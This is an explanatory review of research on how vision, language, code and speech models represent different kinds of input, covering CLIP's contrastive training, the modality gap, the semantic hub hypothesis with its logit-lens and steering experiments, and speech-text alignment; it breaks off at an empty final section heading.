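In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but the model learned slowly because very different texts can accompany the same picture. A simpler model that predicted which words occurred, ignoring their order, learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times as fast. Switching to the easier task of matching captions to images made training a further four times as efficient.

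Each training step uses a batch of N pairs, with N = 32,768 for CLIP. The image encoder turns every image into a vector, the text encoder does the same for every caption, and a matrix multiplication after each encoder gives all the vectors the same number of dimensions. The model then rescales each vector to length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity, and computes this similarity for all N × N combinations of image and caption. With xᵢ as the embedding of image i and yⱼ as that of caption j, the loss for choosing captions is

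L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among all N. A second loss has the same form but measures how well the model matches an image to each caption, and training minimises the average of the two. The temperature τ determines how strongly a difference in similarity affects these probabilities. Training also adjusts τ, which starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01, the lowest value CLIP's developers allowed.

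Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the only other caption in the batch. At a temperature of 1, the right caption gets a probability of 0.52. At a temperature of 0.01, the difference of 0.10 is scaled up to 10 before the exponential, and the probability exceeds 0.9999. Similarities of 0.80 and 0.70 would give the same probabilities. The loss therefore depends on how much the matching pair's similarity exceeds the others, and it can be low even when the matching image and caption are not close together.

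To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes each possible class as a caption and picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and written names

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found single neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to one subject in several forms. The best-known neuron responds to a picture of a spider, to a picture of the word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. OpenAI's summary compares it to a neuron in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. The researchers examined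 each neuron by finding the images that activated it most and optimising an artificial image to activate it as strongly as possible. Most neurons in the version of CLIP they studied were easy to interpret.

Some concepts had no neuron of their own. For example, CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspect the information is encoded as a direction or a more complicated pattern across many neurons.

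The word "spider" reached the neuron as pixels, without involving the text encoder. The finding is therefore about how the image encoder represents objects and writing, not whether the two encoders agree. In the image encoder, writing can partly substitute for an object. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and the researchers made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating that neuron. Handwritten words in ordinary photographs also often misled the model. These errors are stronger evidence than a neuron's responses alone because the writing changed CLIP's classification.

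### How large the gap is and where it comes from

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the outputs of CLIP's two encoders for 5,000 images and captions from COCO. The embeddings lie on a unit sphere, where opposite points are 2 apart. The average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.82 apart, and the two sets of embeddings occupied separate regions. The paper named this separation the modality gap and also found it in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

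The gap arises partly because the two encoders' embeddings start in different regions. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so any two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between embeddings was 0.99, and the cone also appeared when the inputs were random noise. Liang and colleagues trace this effect to the nonlinear functions between layers and prove that a wide layer with random weights will usually make two vectors more similar. When they initialised a network 25 times, each set of random weights produced a different cone, so two encoders will start apart even if both process the same data.

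At a low temperature, closing this initial gap raises the loss, so training tends to keep it. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82, while at higher temperatures a smaller gap gave a lower loss. They also trained two models from scratch on COCO. In the model with ordinary random initial weights, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they first rotated the text embeddings to reduce the gap to 0.04, and training widened it to 0.75.

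Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, removed the differences in data and initialisation at the same time. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of altered copies of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the centres of the two encoders' embeddings ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could always identify which encoder had produced an embedding. At temperatures of about 0.09 and above, the distance was roughly 0.07 and the classifier did little better than chance. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a similar result and proposes the name "contrastive gap", since the separation does not require two modalities.

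Mager and colleagues' explanation starts from the pairs that a model gets wrong. At a very low temperature, the loss for such an image is roughly

(highest similarity with any caption − similarity with its own caption) / τ

If an image scores 0.50 with its own caption and 0.60 with a nearly identical one, the loss at τ = 0.01 is about 10. If the encoders then move all the image's similarities halfway towards their average, the difference falls to 0.05 and the loss to about 5, although the ranking is still wrong. The same change barely raises the loss for images that the model already matches correctly, as long as their margins remain several times larger than τ. A narrow range of similarities means that the captions form a tight cluster at some distance from the image. This fits a small simulation by Liang and colleagues with six image–text pairs on a sphere, two of them mismatched. At low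 temperature, the loss was lower with a gap between the image and text embeddings, but not after they removed the mismatch.

*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists insufficient training and biased information in the data among the other proposed causes. Both may affect the size of the gap in CLIP, but the digit experiment shows that a gap can arise even when the two types of data do not differ.

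### Why retrieval works despite the gap

When a user searches for a caption, every candidate is a text, so every candidate lies on the far side of the gap. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, express this by splitting each embedding into its coordinate β along the direction of the gap and a remainder, marked ⊥. The similarity of image x and text t is then

x · t = x⊥ · t⊥ + βₓβₜ

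Suppose β is 0.6 for images and −0.4 for texts. The last term is then −0.24 for every caption. If the remainders give 0.50 for the right caption and 0.40 for a wrong one, the totals are 0.26 and 0.16. The gap lowers both scores equally, so the right caption still comes first.

The ranking changes if the collection also contains images. An unrelated image has β = 0.6, so the last term is +0.36. Even if its remainder adds only 0.30, its total is 0.66, above the right caption's 0.26. CLIP's embeddings pass the first section's comparison test for closeness because that test compares a matching caption only with other captions. But its image and text embeddings are not interchangeable in a mixed search, where an image and its caption would get very different scores for the same query.

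Sharma and Saxena measured both effects in five CLIP and SigLIP encoders (SigLIP is a similar model from Google). A single direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9 per cent of the squared distance between the centres. In mixed collections where the relevant item was always in the other modality, the encoders almost never ranked it in the top ten. NDCG@10, a ranking score that is 1 for a perfect top ten, was 0.0002. It rose to 0.216 when Sharma and Saxena removed the gap direction, but removing random directions made no difference.

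Removing the gap direction made ordinary caption and image search worse. The average share of queries with a correct result near the top fell by 0.07 from 0.85, because the coordinate β varies slightly between captions and this variation helps to rank them. Rescaling the shortened vectors to length 1 doubled the drop to 0.14, because it inflated the scores of candidates with large gap coordinates.

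### Whether closing the gap helps

In Sharma and Saxena's tests, subtracting each modality's mean worked better overall than removing one direction. It raised classification accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the mixed-search score by 0.17, and lowered the ordinary retrieval score by only 0.014. Liang and colleagues simply moved the embeddings to vary the distance between them, which had small and inconsistent effects. The best setting improved accuracy by 0.1 to 2.4 points on five classification tasks, but some tasks favoured a larger gap and others a smaller one.

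Mager and colleagues changed the training instead. They swapped the image and caption in some of each batch's pairs, so that some mismatched combinations consisted of two texts or two images. A gap then increases the training loss, because two unrelated captions in the same region would score as more similar than an image and its own caption. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with this method and three alternatives.

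| Training | Distance between centres | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Standard loss with added terms for closeness and even spread | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| 1 per cent of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50 per cent of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

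Two methods reached the same distance of 0.12, but their ImageNet accuracy differed by more than ten points, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how well a model performs. Retrieval barely changed except at the high temperature, which also weakened the penalty for near misses. These results come from fine-tuning a model that already had a gap, and training from scratch might give different results. An earlier analysis, which *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) summarises, found that closing the gap helped retrieval in particular, while classification depended more on how evenly the embeddings were spread. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to remove features specific to one modality, which closed the gap without harming performance.

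### Photographs and pictures of words in the same encoder

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) studied at what stage the image encoder connects an object with its name, which the gap between the two encoders does not reveal. Like Goh and colleagues, they gave the image encoder photographs and pictures of written labels. They used 143 classes from Caltech-256, an object-recognition dataset, and all 1,000 from ImageNet, with 50 photographs per class and labels in varied fonts and sizes on varied backgrounds. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier on the photographs and tested it on the labels, then did the reverse. High accuracy would mean that a photograph of a horse and the written word "horse" share features that identify the class.

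The researchers compared three encoders with about a billion parameters each. One was MetaCLIP, a version of CLIP. The other two, a DINO model and a masked autoencoder (MAE), learned without captions. An MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images. In MetaCLIP, recognition of photographs improved steeply from about 40 per cent of the way through the layers, and recognition of written labels from about 60 per cent, but transfer between the two began to rise noticeably only after 90 per cent. DINO and MAE also learned to recognise both, but transfer stayed near chance at every layer, so good recognition of each type was evidently not enough to connect them.

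A DINO model with 7 billion parameters, trained without captions on 8 billion images, also showed transfer in its deep layers. Models with 300 million and 2 billion parameters, both trained on 2 billion images, did not, so size alone made little difference over that range. The largest model had both more parameters and more data, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Training a DINO model on images selected for their text improved transfer only modestly. Photographs of shop signs and packaging may teach such a model some links between words and things, but Karki and colleagues did not test this directly.

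Some of the apparent match between a photograph and a word could come from spelling, so the researchers paired 90 class names with unrelated words that differed by one letter, such as "horse" with "house" and "goose" with "noose". In the early and middle layers of all three encoders, a photograph was about as similar to the distractor as to the right word. In MetaCLIP's deepest layers, both similarities fell, but similarity to the right word fell less. This difference did not appear in DINO or MAE. Other classifiers recovered information about written words from MetaCLIP in a matching order: letters early, parts of speech most clearly in the middle, and categories of meaning only at about 90 per cent depth.

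To test relations, Karki and colleagues composed scenes from pictures of 20 kinds of fruit and matched them to written descriptions such as "3 apples", "tiny orange" and "apple right of banana". In its deepest layers, MetaCLIP ranked the right match first much more often than chance, though its scores were low. It did best on number, then size, and worst on direction.

These scores are weak evidence that the encoder represents the relations themselves. The number task has 80 descriptions, four per fruit, so a model that recognised only the fruit would be right a quarter of the time, compared with one time in 80 by chance. The direction task is also harder, with 1,520 descriptions. These include both "apple right of banana" and "banana left of apple", which describe the same scene, so unless the scoring accepts either, some correct matches will count as errors. The spelling and classification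 tests give better support for a late connection between objects and their names. They show that the information is available in the deep layers, while the piggy-bank experiment shows that writing can change CLIP's answer.

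## The semantic hub experiments on text, code, images and audio

CLIP's training directly rewarded similar embeddings for an image and its caption. Most language models that accept images, sound or code learn only to predict the next token, which doesn't require a photograph and its caption to produce similar hidden states. Wu and colleagues propose that the hidden states become similar anyway. According to their semantic hub hypothesis, a transformer's early layers convert every type of input into one shared space, its middle layers do most of the processing there, and its last layers convert the result into the form the output needs. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a "hub" in the brain's anterior temporal lobe combines information from "spokes" such as the visual and auditory cortices.

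In the second part of the hypothesis, Wu and colleagues expect words from the language that dominates a model's training data, which is English for most models, to describe the shared space even when the input is Chinese, Python or a photograph. This extends a finding from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). When the language model Llama-2 did simple tasks such as translating or repeating single words, its middle layers were closer to English words than to words of the language it had to produce.

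### Two tests and six types of data

One test is the comparison for closeness: a matching pair from two data types must have more similar hidden states than a non-matching pair. The other, which can be called the anchoring test, uses the logit lens. Suppose a model has read a Chinese prefix that means "This paper is so hard to". Let h be its hidden state at some layer. The model passes the test at that layer if

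p("write" | h) > p(the Chinese word for "write" | h)

where p is the probability that the logit lens gives. The middle layers should favour the English word, although the model will eventually output the Chinese one. This test looks at the word the model is about to predict, while the closeness test compares what it has read.

Wu and colleagues could not run both tests on every type of data. A model such as LLaVA takes images but produces only text, so it has no output token for an image patch that could be compared with the English word. For images, sounds and formal semantics, they used the logit lens only to check whether suitable words scored higher than unsuitable ones.

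| Data type | Matching pairs | Logit-lens readings | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese or Spanish text | 5,260 sentence pairs | 1,000 prefixes | 2,000 prefixes |
| Arithmetic | 1,123 expression pairs | 1,123 expressions | 846 sums |
| Python | none | 6,923 commas, 540 arguments | 159 function calls |
| Formal semantics | 2,233 sentences | 6,554 names | none |
| Images | 1,000 images with captions | 2,304 patches of plain colour | 48 cases |
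| Sounds | 1,000 clips with labels | 1,000 clips | 1,000 clips |

### Translations and arithmetic

Wu and colleagues tested translations on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. English dominates the training data of Llama-2 and Llama-3, Chinese dominates that of Baichuan-2, and BLOOM's is a fairly balanced mixture of languages. They added "This represents" or its Chinese equivalent after each sentence, because a model that reaches the end of a Chinese sentence often switches to its dominant language. In all four models, the representations of translations were more similar than those of non-matching sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

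The anchoring test on Llama-3 used Chinese text from Wikipedia. In the early layers, the logit lens recovered neither the Chinese word nor its English translation better than chance. From layer 17 to layer 31, near the end of the model, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one. Wu and colleagues then used 10,000 sentences to estimate which language the hidden states resembled overall. When the Llama models were given Chinese, their middle layers resembled English and only the last layers resembled Chinese. Baichuan-2 showed the reverse pattern, with middle layers that resembled Chinese even when it was given English. This makes it unlikely that the logit lens simply favours English. Llama models with 70 billion parameters behaved similarly to the smaller ones.

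BLOOM passed the closeness test, but its middle layers did not clearly match any language. The nearest tokens there were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. A model can therefore have a shared space that no single language describes, so evidence for the first part of the hypothesis does not necessarily support the second.

The representations of arithmetic expressions in digits were very similar to those of the same expressions in words. Wu and colleagues expected this, because the embeddings of "5" and "five" are already close, and a model that ignored word order would show the same similarity. They found it more interesting that the representation of "5+3" was also more similar to that of "two plus six" than to those of expressions with a different value.

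That result doesn't necessarily mean the model represents the value. The second number in every expression is a single digit, so two sums with the same value have first numbers no more than eight apart. "45+3" and "forty-four plus four" both equal 48, but they also share a tens digit, unlike most pairs with different values. Comparing expressions equal to 48 with expressions equal to 49 would show how much the value itself contributes.

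The anchoring result for arithmetic is also weaker than the one for Chinese. The test requires the English word to be clearly more probable than the digit, but after a prefix such as "8=5+", Llama-3 gave "three" and "3" similar probabilities until about layer 25, and then the digit dominated. However, when Wu and colleagues plotted the hidden states for 100 such prefixes in a few dimensions, the path from layer to layer passed through the region of the English number words before it reached the digits.

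### Python lists and function arguments

The experiments on code cover only anchoring. Wu and colleagues took programs from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python exercises, and applied the logit lens to Llama-2 at each comma inside a list. After "[1.0, 2.0," a Python program might continue with "3.0", whereas an English sentence would often continue with "and". In the middle layers, "and" was more probable than the actual next token, but in the last layers it was less probable.

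"And" is also a Python keyword, so it could have appeared because the model was processing code. The researchers compared it with two other Python keywords, "or" and "not", and both were less probable. But "and" is much more common than either in ordinary English, so frequency might explain part of the difference.

The second experiment concerns function arguments. Python's "range" function takes arguments named "start", "end" and "step", for which a programmer supplies values. Wu and colleagues call each name the argument's semantic role. At the token before each argument, the hidden state in the early and middle layers was closer to the role than to the value or expression in the program, while in the last layers it was closer to the value or expression.

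This shows that Llama-2 represents the role of the next argument before it predicts a particular argument. It is less clear that the role is an English concept, because names such as "start" and "end" are programming vocabulary as well as English words. For functions defined in the same program, the researchers took the role from the definition, so the name may already have appeared in the code given to the model.

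Neither experiment compares a program with an English sentence of the same meaning. Wu and colleagues considered pairing functions with their descriptions, but found the correspondence often too abstract and inexact to produce similar representations. This finding, which appears only in a footnote, is their most direct evidence on whether code and prose have nearby vectors, and it is negative. The reason may be that a function and its description match too loosely. Drawings written as code can be matched more closely with the names of what they depict.

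### Sentences and their formal semantics

The experiment with formal semantics, a notation that states who did what to whom, had the strictest controls. It used COGS, a dataset that pairs artificial English sentences with their structures in this notation. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the structure lists Eleanor as the agent, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the theme (the thing sold).

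A sentence and its structure share most of their words, so the higher similarity of matching pairs could reflect vocabulary alone. To test this, Wu and colleagues swapped the two names in the structure, so that Evelyn sold the cake to Eleanor, which changed the meaning but kept the same words. The sentence was still more similar to the correct structure than to the swapped one. This held even when they shuffled the order of the statements in the structure, which rules out a simple match between word positions. BLOOM did little better than chance, and the researchers suggest that weaker models may rely less on shared representations of this kind.

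The other experiments used random mismatches, which only require a model to register roughly what a text is about. This one required the model to combine the names with their roles. However, it used only written symbols, and nobody can swap the roles in a photograph without changing anything else.

The researchers also checked whether a hidden state indicates the role of the name that comes next. They replaced names at random, so that the model could not have memorised the sentences, and compared the logit-lens probabilities of "agent", "recipient" and "theme". Llama-3 almost always gave "agent" the highest probability, but after they subtracted each word's average probability, the correct role ranked highest in the middle and later layers. Llama-2 did not show this pattern.

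### Images and sounds

For images, Wu and colleagues tested LLaVA-7B, an adapter-based model, and Chameleon-7B, an early-fusion model. In both, the representation of a COCO image was more similar to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. But LLaVA receives images through a pretrained encoder, so its result cannot show how much of the match comes from the language model itself.

The logit lens gave clearer results for LLaVA than for Chameleon. When LLaVA processed images of plain red, green, blue or black, the token nearest to a patch was the right colour word in just over 20 per cent of cases at the best layers, far above chance in a vocabulary of thousands of tokens. With photographs, the logit lens gave nouns from the right caption a higher probability than unrelated nouns in both models.

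A finer test used labels marking which object each image patch shows. LLaVA's patches matched their own labels much better than random labels. Chameleon's did so at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. Later studies disagree about the layer at which images and words align.

For sound, the researchers used SALMONN, a language model that takes audio input, and ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking" and "playing cello". In the middle layers, clips were more similar to their own labels than to other labels, and the logit lens favoured words from the right label. A label like "duck quacking" identifies little more than a recording's source, so the test mainly shows that the model distinguishes sources. A transcript matches a spoken sentence far more exactly than such a label matches a clip.

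### Changing the output with English words

The evidence described so far consists of similarities that the model might not use. To test whether it uses them, Wu and colleagues changed hidden states with vectors from English words and observed the output.

In the language experiment, the researchers subtracted the hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good" at layer 17 and added a multiple of the resulting vector at the start of a Spanish or Chinese text. Llama-3's continuations became more positive, or more negative when the researchers reversed the vector. English words worked about as well as words in the text's own language, with little loss of fluency. The researchers used hidden states instead of the models' output vectors because the output vectors for "Good" and "Bad" might differ in the same way as those for "Bueno" and "Malo". Steering with output vectors could then have worked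 because the vocabularies were parallel, even without a shared middle space.

In the arithmetic experiment, Llama-2 and Llama-3 received sums such as "4=1+3". Wu and colleagues used a vector to change the hidden state at the plus sign so that the next number would be one smaller. They computed this vector from prompts in words, such as "Eight equals to five plus", whose last hidden state should represent "three". The change succeeded only if the model wrote the smaller number and then corrected the sum, as in "4=1+2+1". At the best intervention strength, it succeeded on more than 90 per cent of sums.

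The researchers took the correction as a sign that the intervention had altered the model's reasoning. But the model writes "+1" only after the visible text is "4=1+2", which a model that can add might complete correctly without any lasting internal change. The change of digit is more informative, because a vector from a sentence in words caused it. The intervention also came late, at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2, so it may affect the choice of output more than the calculation.

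For Python, the researchers took 159 calls that Llama-2 would complete as "range(end)" and tried to make it write the equivalent "range(0, end)" instead. At layer 17, they added the output vector for "start" minus the one for "end" to the hidden state of the opening bracket. This worked in up to 67 per cent of cases. "Start" names the role of the missing argument, but the model had to write "0", so repeating the added word cannot explain the result. The result supports the claim that Llama-2 uses representations of argument roles in code, though the same doubt remains about whether they count as English.

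In the image experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced Chameleon's hidden states instead of adding a vector to them. Each image showed two colours, and they replaced the hidden states for the patches of one colour from a chosen layer onwards. The new vector was the output vector for a third colour's name minus the output vector for the original colour's name. They then asked the model which two colours the image contained. The replacement could have made the model more likely to name the third colour for both halves of the image, so they counted a success only when it named both the new colour and the untouched one correctly. At the best layer, it did so in more than 80 per cent of the 48 cases.

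This experiment is the paper's closest test of whether images and text are interchangeable. It shows that Chameleon's later layers can use a word's vector in place of an image patch's vector, but it does not test the reverse. It covers only four colours because the model could not reliably recognise others. Even without an intervention, the model failed at harder questions, such as which flag has the two colours. The inserted vector also stays the same through all later layers, unlike a normal hidden state, so the experiment may partly show that the model can read a word at an unusual position.

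The researchers played SALMONN an animal sound and asked whether the animal was a mammal. At layer 13, they added the output vector for another animal's name and subtracted the one for the original animal. Replacing a mammal with a non-mammal made "yes" less likely, and the reverse made it more likely. Both effects grew with the strength of the intervention. Neither "yes" nor "no" is the inserted word, so the model must have used information about the new animal.

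These interventions are better evidence for a shared space than the similarity scores, because a random disturbance would rarely produce outcomes as specific as those for arithmetic and colours. The interventions do not show whether the model normally reaches its answers this way.

### How much the similarity tests establish

The closeness test is easy to pass. CLIP's embeddings and the earlier four-vector example both pass it despite a modality gap. A model can therefore pass even if its data types occupy large separate regions and share only a small component. Wu and colleagues use relative similarity because absolute values are hard to interpret in spaces with thousands of dimensions. That is a fair reason, but "near one another" then means only nearer than average.

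The mismatches for images were also easy, because two random photographs from COCO usually show different things. Captions also match their images less closely than translations match their source texts, so comparing the two sets of scores cannot show which type of data a model handles better.

The anchoring results depend on the logit lens, which assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last layer. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) describes this assumption as often untrue. An alternative, the tuned lens, learns a conversion for each layer, but the conversion is trained to predict the model's final output. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided it in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* because it might hide an intermediate English word.

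*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the plain logit lens to image patches in layers 26 to 28 of a vision-language model and obtained mostly function words and punctuation, such as "a", "in" and a comma. Removing a component that text representations share yielded "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck" from the same patches. This component had hidden the content that the hub hypothesis predicts. Chameleon's weak readings therefore don't necessarily mean that its patches lack a link to words, and the success of the colour intervention suggests that some link exists.

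### What later studies confirmed and qualified

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the language results to French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carry much of a sentence's meaning, the logit lens showed representations close to English before the model produced the word in the target language. Steering vectors from English also worked better than vectors from the language of the text. This is a stronger result than that of Wu and colleagues, who found that the two worked about equally well.

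Other models do not fit this pattern. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found no English in the middle layers of the Qwen1.5 family, which is not centred on English. This result and those for Baichuan-2 and BLOOM suggest that the language of the middle layers depends on the training data, and that some models have no dominant one. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) proposes that large models may rely more on separate regions for each language than on a shared one, which would explain why they answer the same question inconsistently in different languages.

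Wu and colleagues see possible drawbacks when a model depends on its dominant language. They cite a conjecture by Wendler and colleagues that the model could apply biases from its English training data to other languages. Number words may also be poorly suited to arithmetic. For example, the Danish word for 92 is built from 2 + (5 − 0.5) × 20.

For code, Kargaran and colleagues tested CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on translation between seven programming languages. They showed each model four translated examples and a fifth program to translate, then classified the ten most probable logit-lens tokens at each layer. From about halfway through the layers, English words and programming keywords became more probable than the correct next token, which overtook them in later layers. For example, when CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust, "interval", "until" and "ten" appeared in the middle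 layers, although none is a keyword in either language.

English words had an advantage in this count, because an English dictionary is far longer than any programming language's list of keywords. The two categories also overlap in words such as "if", "for" and "return". In the second half of Llama 3.1's layers, English words that are also keywords ranked especially high. The study confirms that models pass through word-like representations when they process code, but its results often don't distinguish English from common programming vocabulary.

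Kargaran and colleagues also tested matching pairs, which the earlier experiments on code did not. They used 581 code snippets, each in seven programming languages, and counted how often a snippet was more similar to its counterpart than to every other snippet. This is a much stricter test than comparing the counterpart with the average mismatch. The share of snippets that passed rose through most of the layers and reached about 90 per cent on average just before the last layer. However, the snippets have the same structure and variable names in every language, which makes the task easier. The late peak also fits poorly with a hub in the middle layers, and the comparison does not involve English descriptions.

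How much two programming languages share also depends on the model. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs in Python and Rust, such as loops and return statements. A DeepSeek model shared neurons between the two languages for all seven pairs. Its overall sharing was 1.94 times that of a Qwen model, which treated function definitions in the two languages as largely separate.

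*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) extends the idea of language as a centre to models trained separately. It proposes that the representations of vision and audio models come to resemble those of language models as they improve. This claim is about matching structure between models, so it could be true or false whether or not single models have a semantic hub.

For images, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, repeated the idea of steering with words on a newer model, Qwen3-VL, and with objects instead of plain colours. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that allows for the way later layers transform a hidden state. For a word with output vector u, its direction at an earlier layer is

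v = Jᵀu

where J is a matrix that records how small changes at that layer affect the last layer, averaged over many inputs. The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing.

Murphy and Brostow computed these directions for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only on text, and for the image patches in Qwen3-VL. They used 1,446 words, not including "dog" or "elephant", to find a rotation from Llama's directions to Qwen3-VL's. They then rotated Llama's direction from "dog" to "elephant" and added it to the patches of a photograph of a dog, which changed Qwen3-VL's answer to "elephant". The answer changed only for the part of the image where they added the vector. This result serves the same purpose as the untouched colour in the Chameleon experiment.

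The result is stronger than the colour experiment in one respect, because the vector came from a model that had never processed an image. The vector had to be rotated first, as vectors from separate models must be, so the result shows that the two models' vectors are interchangeable after conversion, not that they were already close. The vector was also added in the last block of Qwen3-VL's vision encoder, before the image reached the language model. The result therefore shows that the rest of the network can use a direction derived from text as if it described an object, but not that the language model's middle layers contain a shared space.

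## Spoken and written sentences in speech models

Spoken sentences allow a stricter comparison than the labelled sounds in the SALMONN experiment. A recording and its transcript contain the same words, so any difference in how a model represents them must come from the form of the input or from what the transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice.

### Why speech produces longer sequences

In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) estimate that a text token takes about 320 milliseconds to say, so a second of speech contains about three. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* that Qwen2-Audio, an adapter-based model, turns each second of speech into 25 vectors. A ten-second question therefore takes up about 31 positions when typed and 250 when spoken. Each word spans several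 speech vectors, and some vectors cover only a pause.

Length adaptation shortens the speech sequence. Some models merge a fixed number of neighbouring vectors. Others use a windowed Q-Former, a small attention network that summarises each short stretch of sound in a fixed number of vectors. With both methods, the number of vectors depends on the duration of the speech, so a sentence drawn out to twice its usual length produces twice as many. DeSTA2 instead produces 64 vectors for a recording of any length. That is about ten times the number of text tokens in two seconds of speech, but only about a third of the number in a minute.

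### Where speech and text converge

*How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares recordings and transcripts of the same sentences in 30 languages from the FLEURS dataset. It tests three models. Seamless, a translation model, has separate encoders for text and speech. SONAR does too, but it pools each sentence into a single vector, and its developers trained it to give a sentence similar vectors across languages and modalities. SALMONN passes text and adapted speech through one language model.

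Lee and colleagues used SVCCA, which keeps the main directions of variation in each set of vectors and then finds pairs of directions, one from each set, along which the two sets correlate most strongly. They chose it because shifting, rotating or stretching a set does not affect the score, which allows comparisons between different parts of a model. A high score therefore means that the two sets have matching structure, even if a constant offset separates them, as it does CLIP's image and text embeddings. They used scores for random vectors of the same size as the baseline.

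In all three models, the similarity between speech and text dipped in the first layers and then rose with depth. Lee and colleagues attribute the dip to early layers specialising in acoustic features for speech and in syntax for text. In SALMONN, the similarity levelled off and fell slightly in later layers, perhaps because the model produces only text. Only SALMONN's result shows convergence inside shared layers, which the semantic hub hypothesis requires. The rise in Seamless and SONAR shows that separate encoders develop similar structures.

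SONAR's pooling and training objective together brought speech and text closest, but using a single vector per sentence limits what the model can do afterwards. The length adaptation in Seamless and SALMONN raised similarity slightly for languages with at least a moderate amount of training data, but had little effect for low-resource languages. Lee and colleagues suggest that the speech vectors for these languages are too weak for the model to learn how to shorten them well, but they did not test this explanation.

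*Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), the successor to SONAR, starts from a better speech encoder, pre-trained on about 4.3 million hours of speech in more than 1,500 languages, 15 times as many languages as its predecessor. Training then minimises |s − x|², where s is the vector for a recording and x is the vector a frozen text encoder gives the transcript. Unlike CLIP's loss, this loss is low only when the two vectors are nearly equal.

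### The modality gap compared with the language gap

Lee and colleagues also compared each written sentence with its translations. In Seamless and SALMONN, a written sentence was usually more similar to its closest written translation than to its own recording. They conclude that modalities differ more than languages do. But the comparison used only the closest of 29 translations, presumably often one in a related language, so it does not show that an average translation is also more similar than the recording. In SONAR, the recording was the closest match for most languages.

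Written translations were generally more similar to one another than spoken ones. At a middle layer of Seamless and SONAR, written sentences grouped mainly by meaning, while spoken sentences grouped by language or language family. Speakers vary in voice, pace and recording conditions, which may make it harder for a model to isolate the meaning.

### Clusters of words in speech and text models

SVCCA does not show what the similar vectors represent. In *From Words to Waves*, Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues (2025) studied this by sorting word vectors into 600 clusters at each layer. For speech, they represented each word by the average of the vectors between its start and end. They counted a cluster as a linguistic concept if at least 90 per cent of its words belonged to one category, such as a part of speech or a type of meaning. The models were BERT, which learned from text; HuBERT, which learned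 from speech; and SeamlessM4T and SpeechT5, which handle both.

In BERT, clusters based on suffixes appeared in the early layers, and those based on grammar and meaning peaked in the middle. In the speech models, linguistic clusters emerged only in the middle layers, peaked in the upper ones and were less common overall. Some of HuBERT's clusters grouped words by sound, such as names that begin like "John". This fits the early dip that Lee and colleagues found. Comparing layer 5 of a speech encoder with layer 5 of a text encoder may therefore mean comparing different stages of processing.

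Ersoy and colleagues also trained large versions of BERT and HuBERT to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, using synthetic speech for HuBERT. The models were similarly accurate on positive sentences (95.0 per cent for BERT and 93.3 per cent for HuBERT), but HuBERT was less accurate on negative ones (87.5 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent for BERT). HuBERT's sentiment clusters were mostly positive, while BERT's were more balanced. These experiments compare each model with human categories, so they do not show whether a spoken word and its written form have similar vectors.

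### How much accuracy falls when a question is spoken

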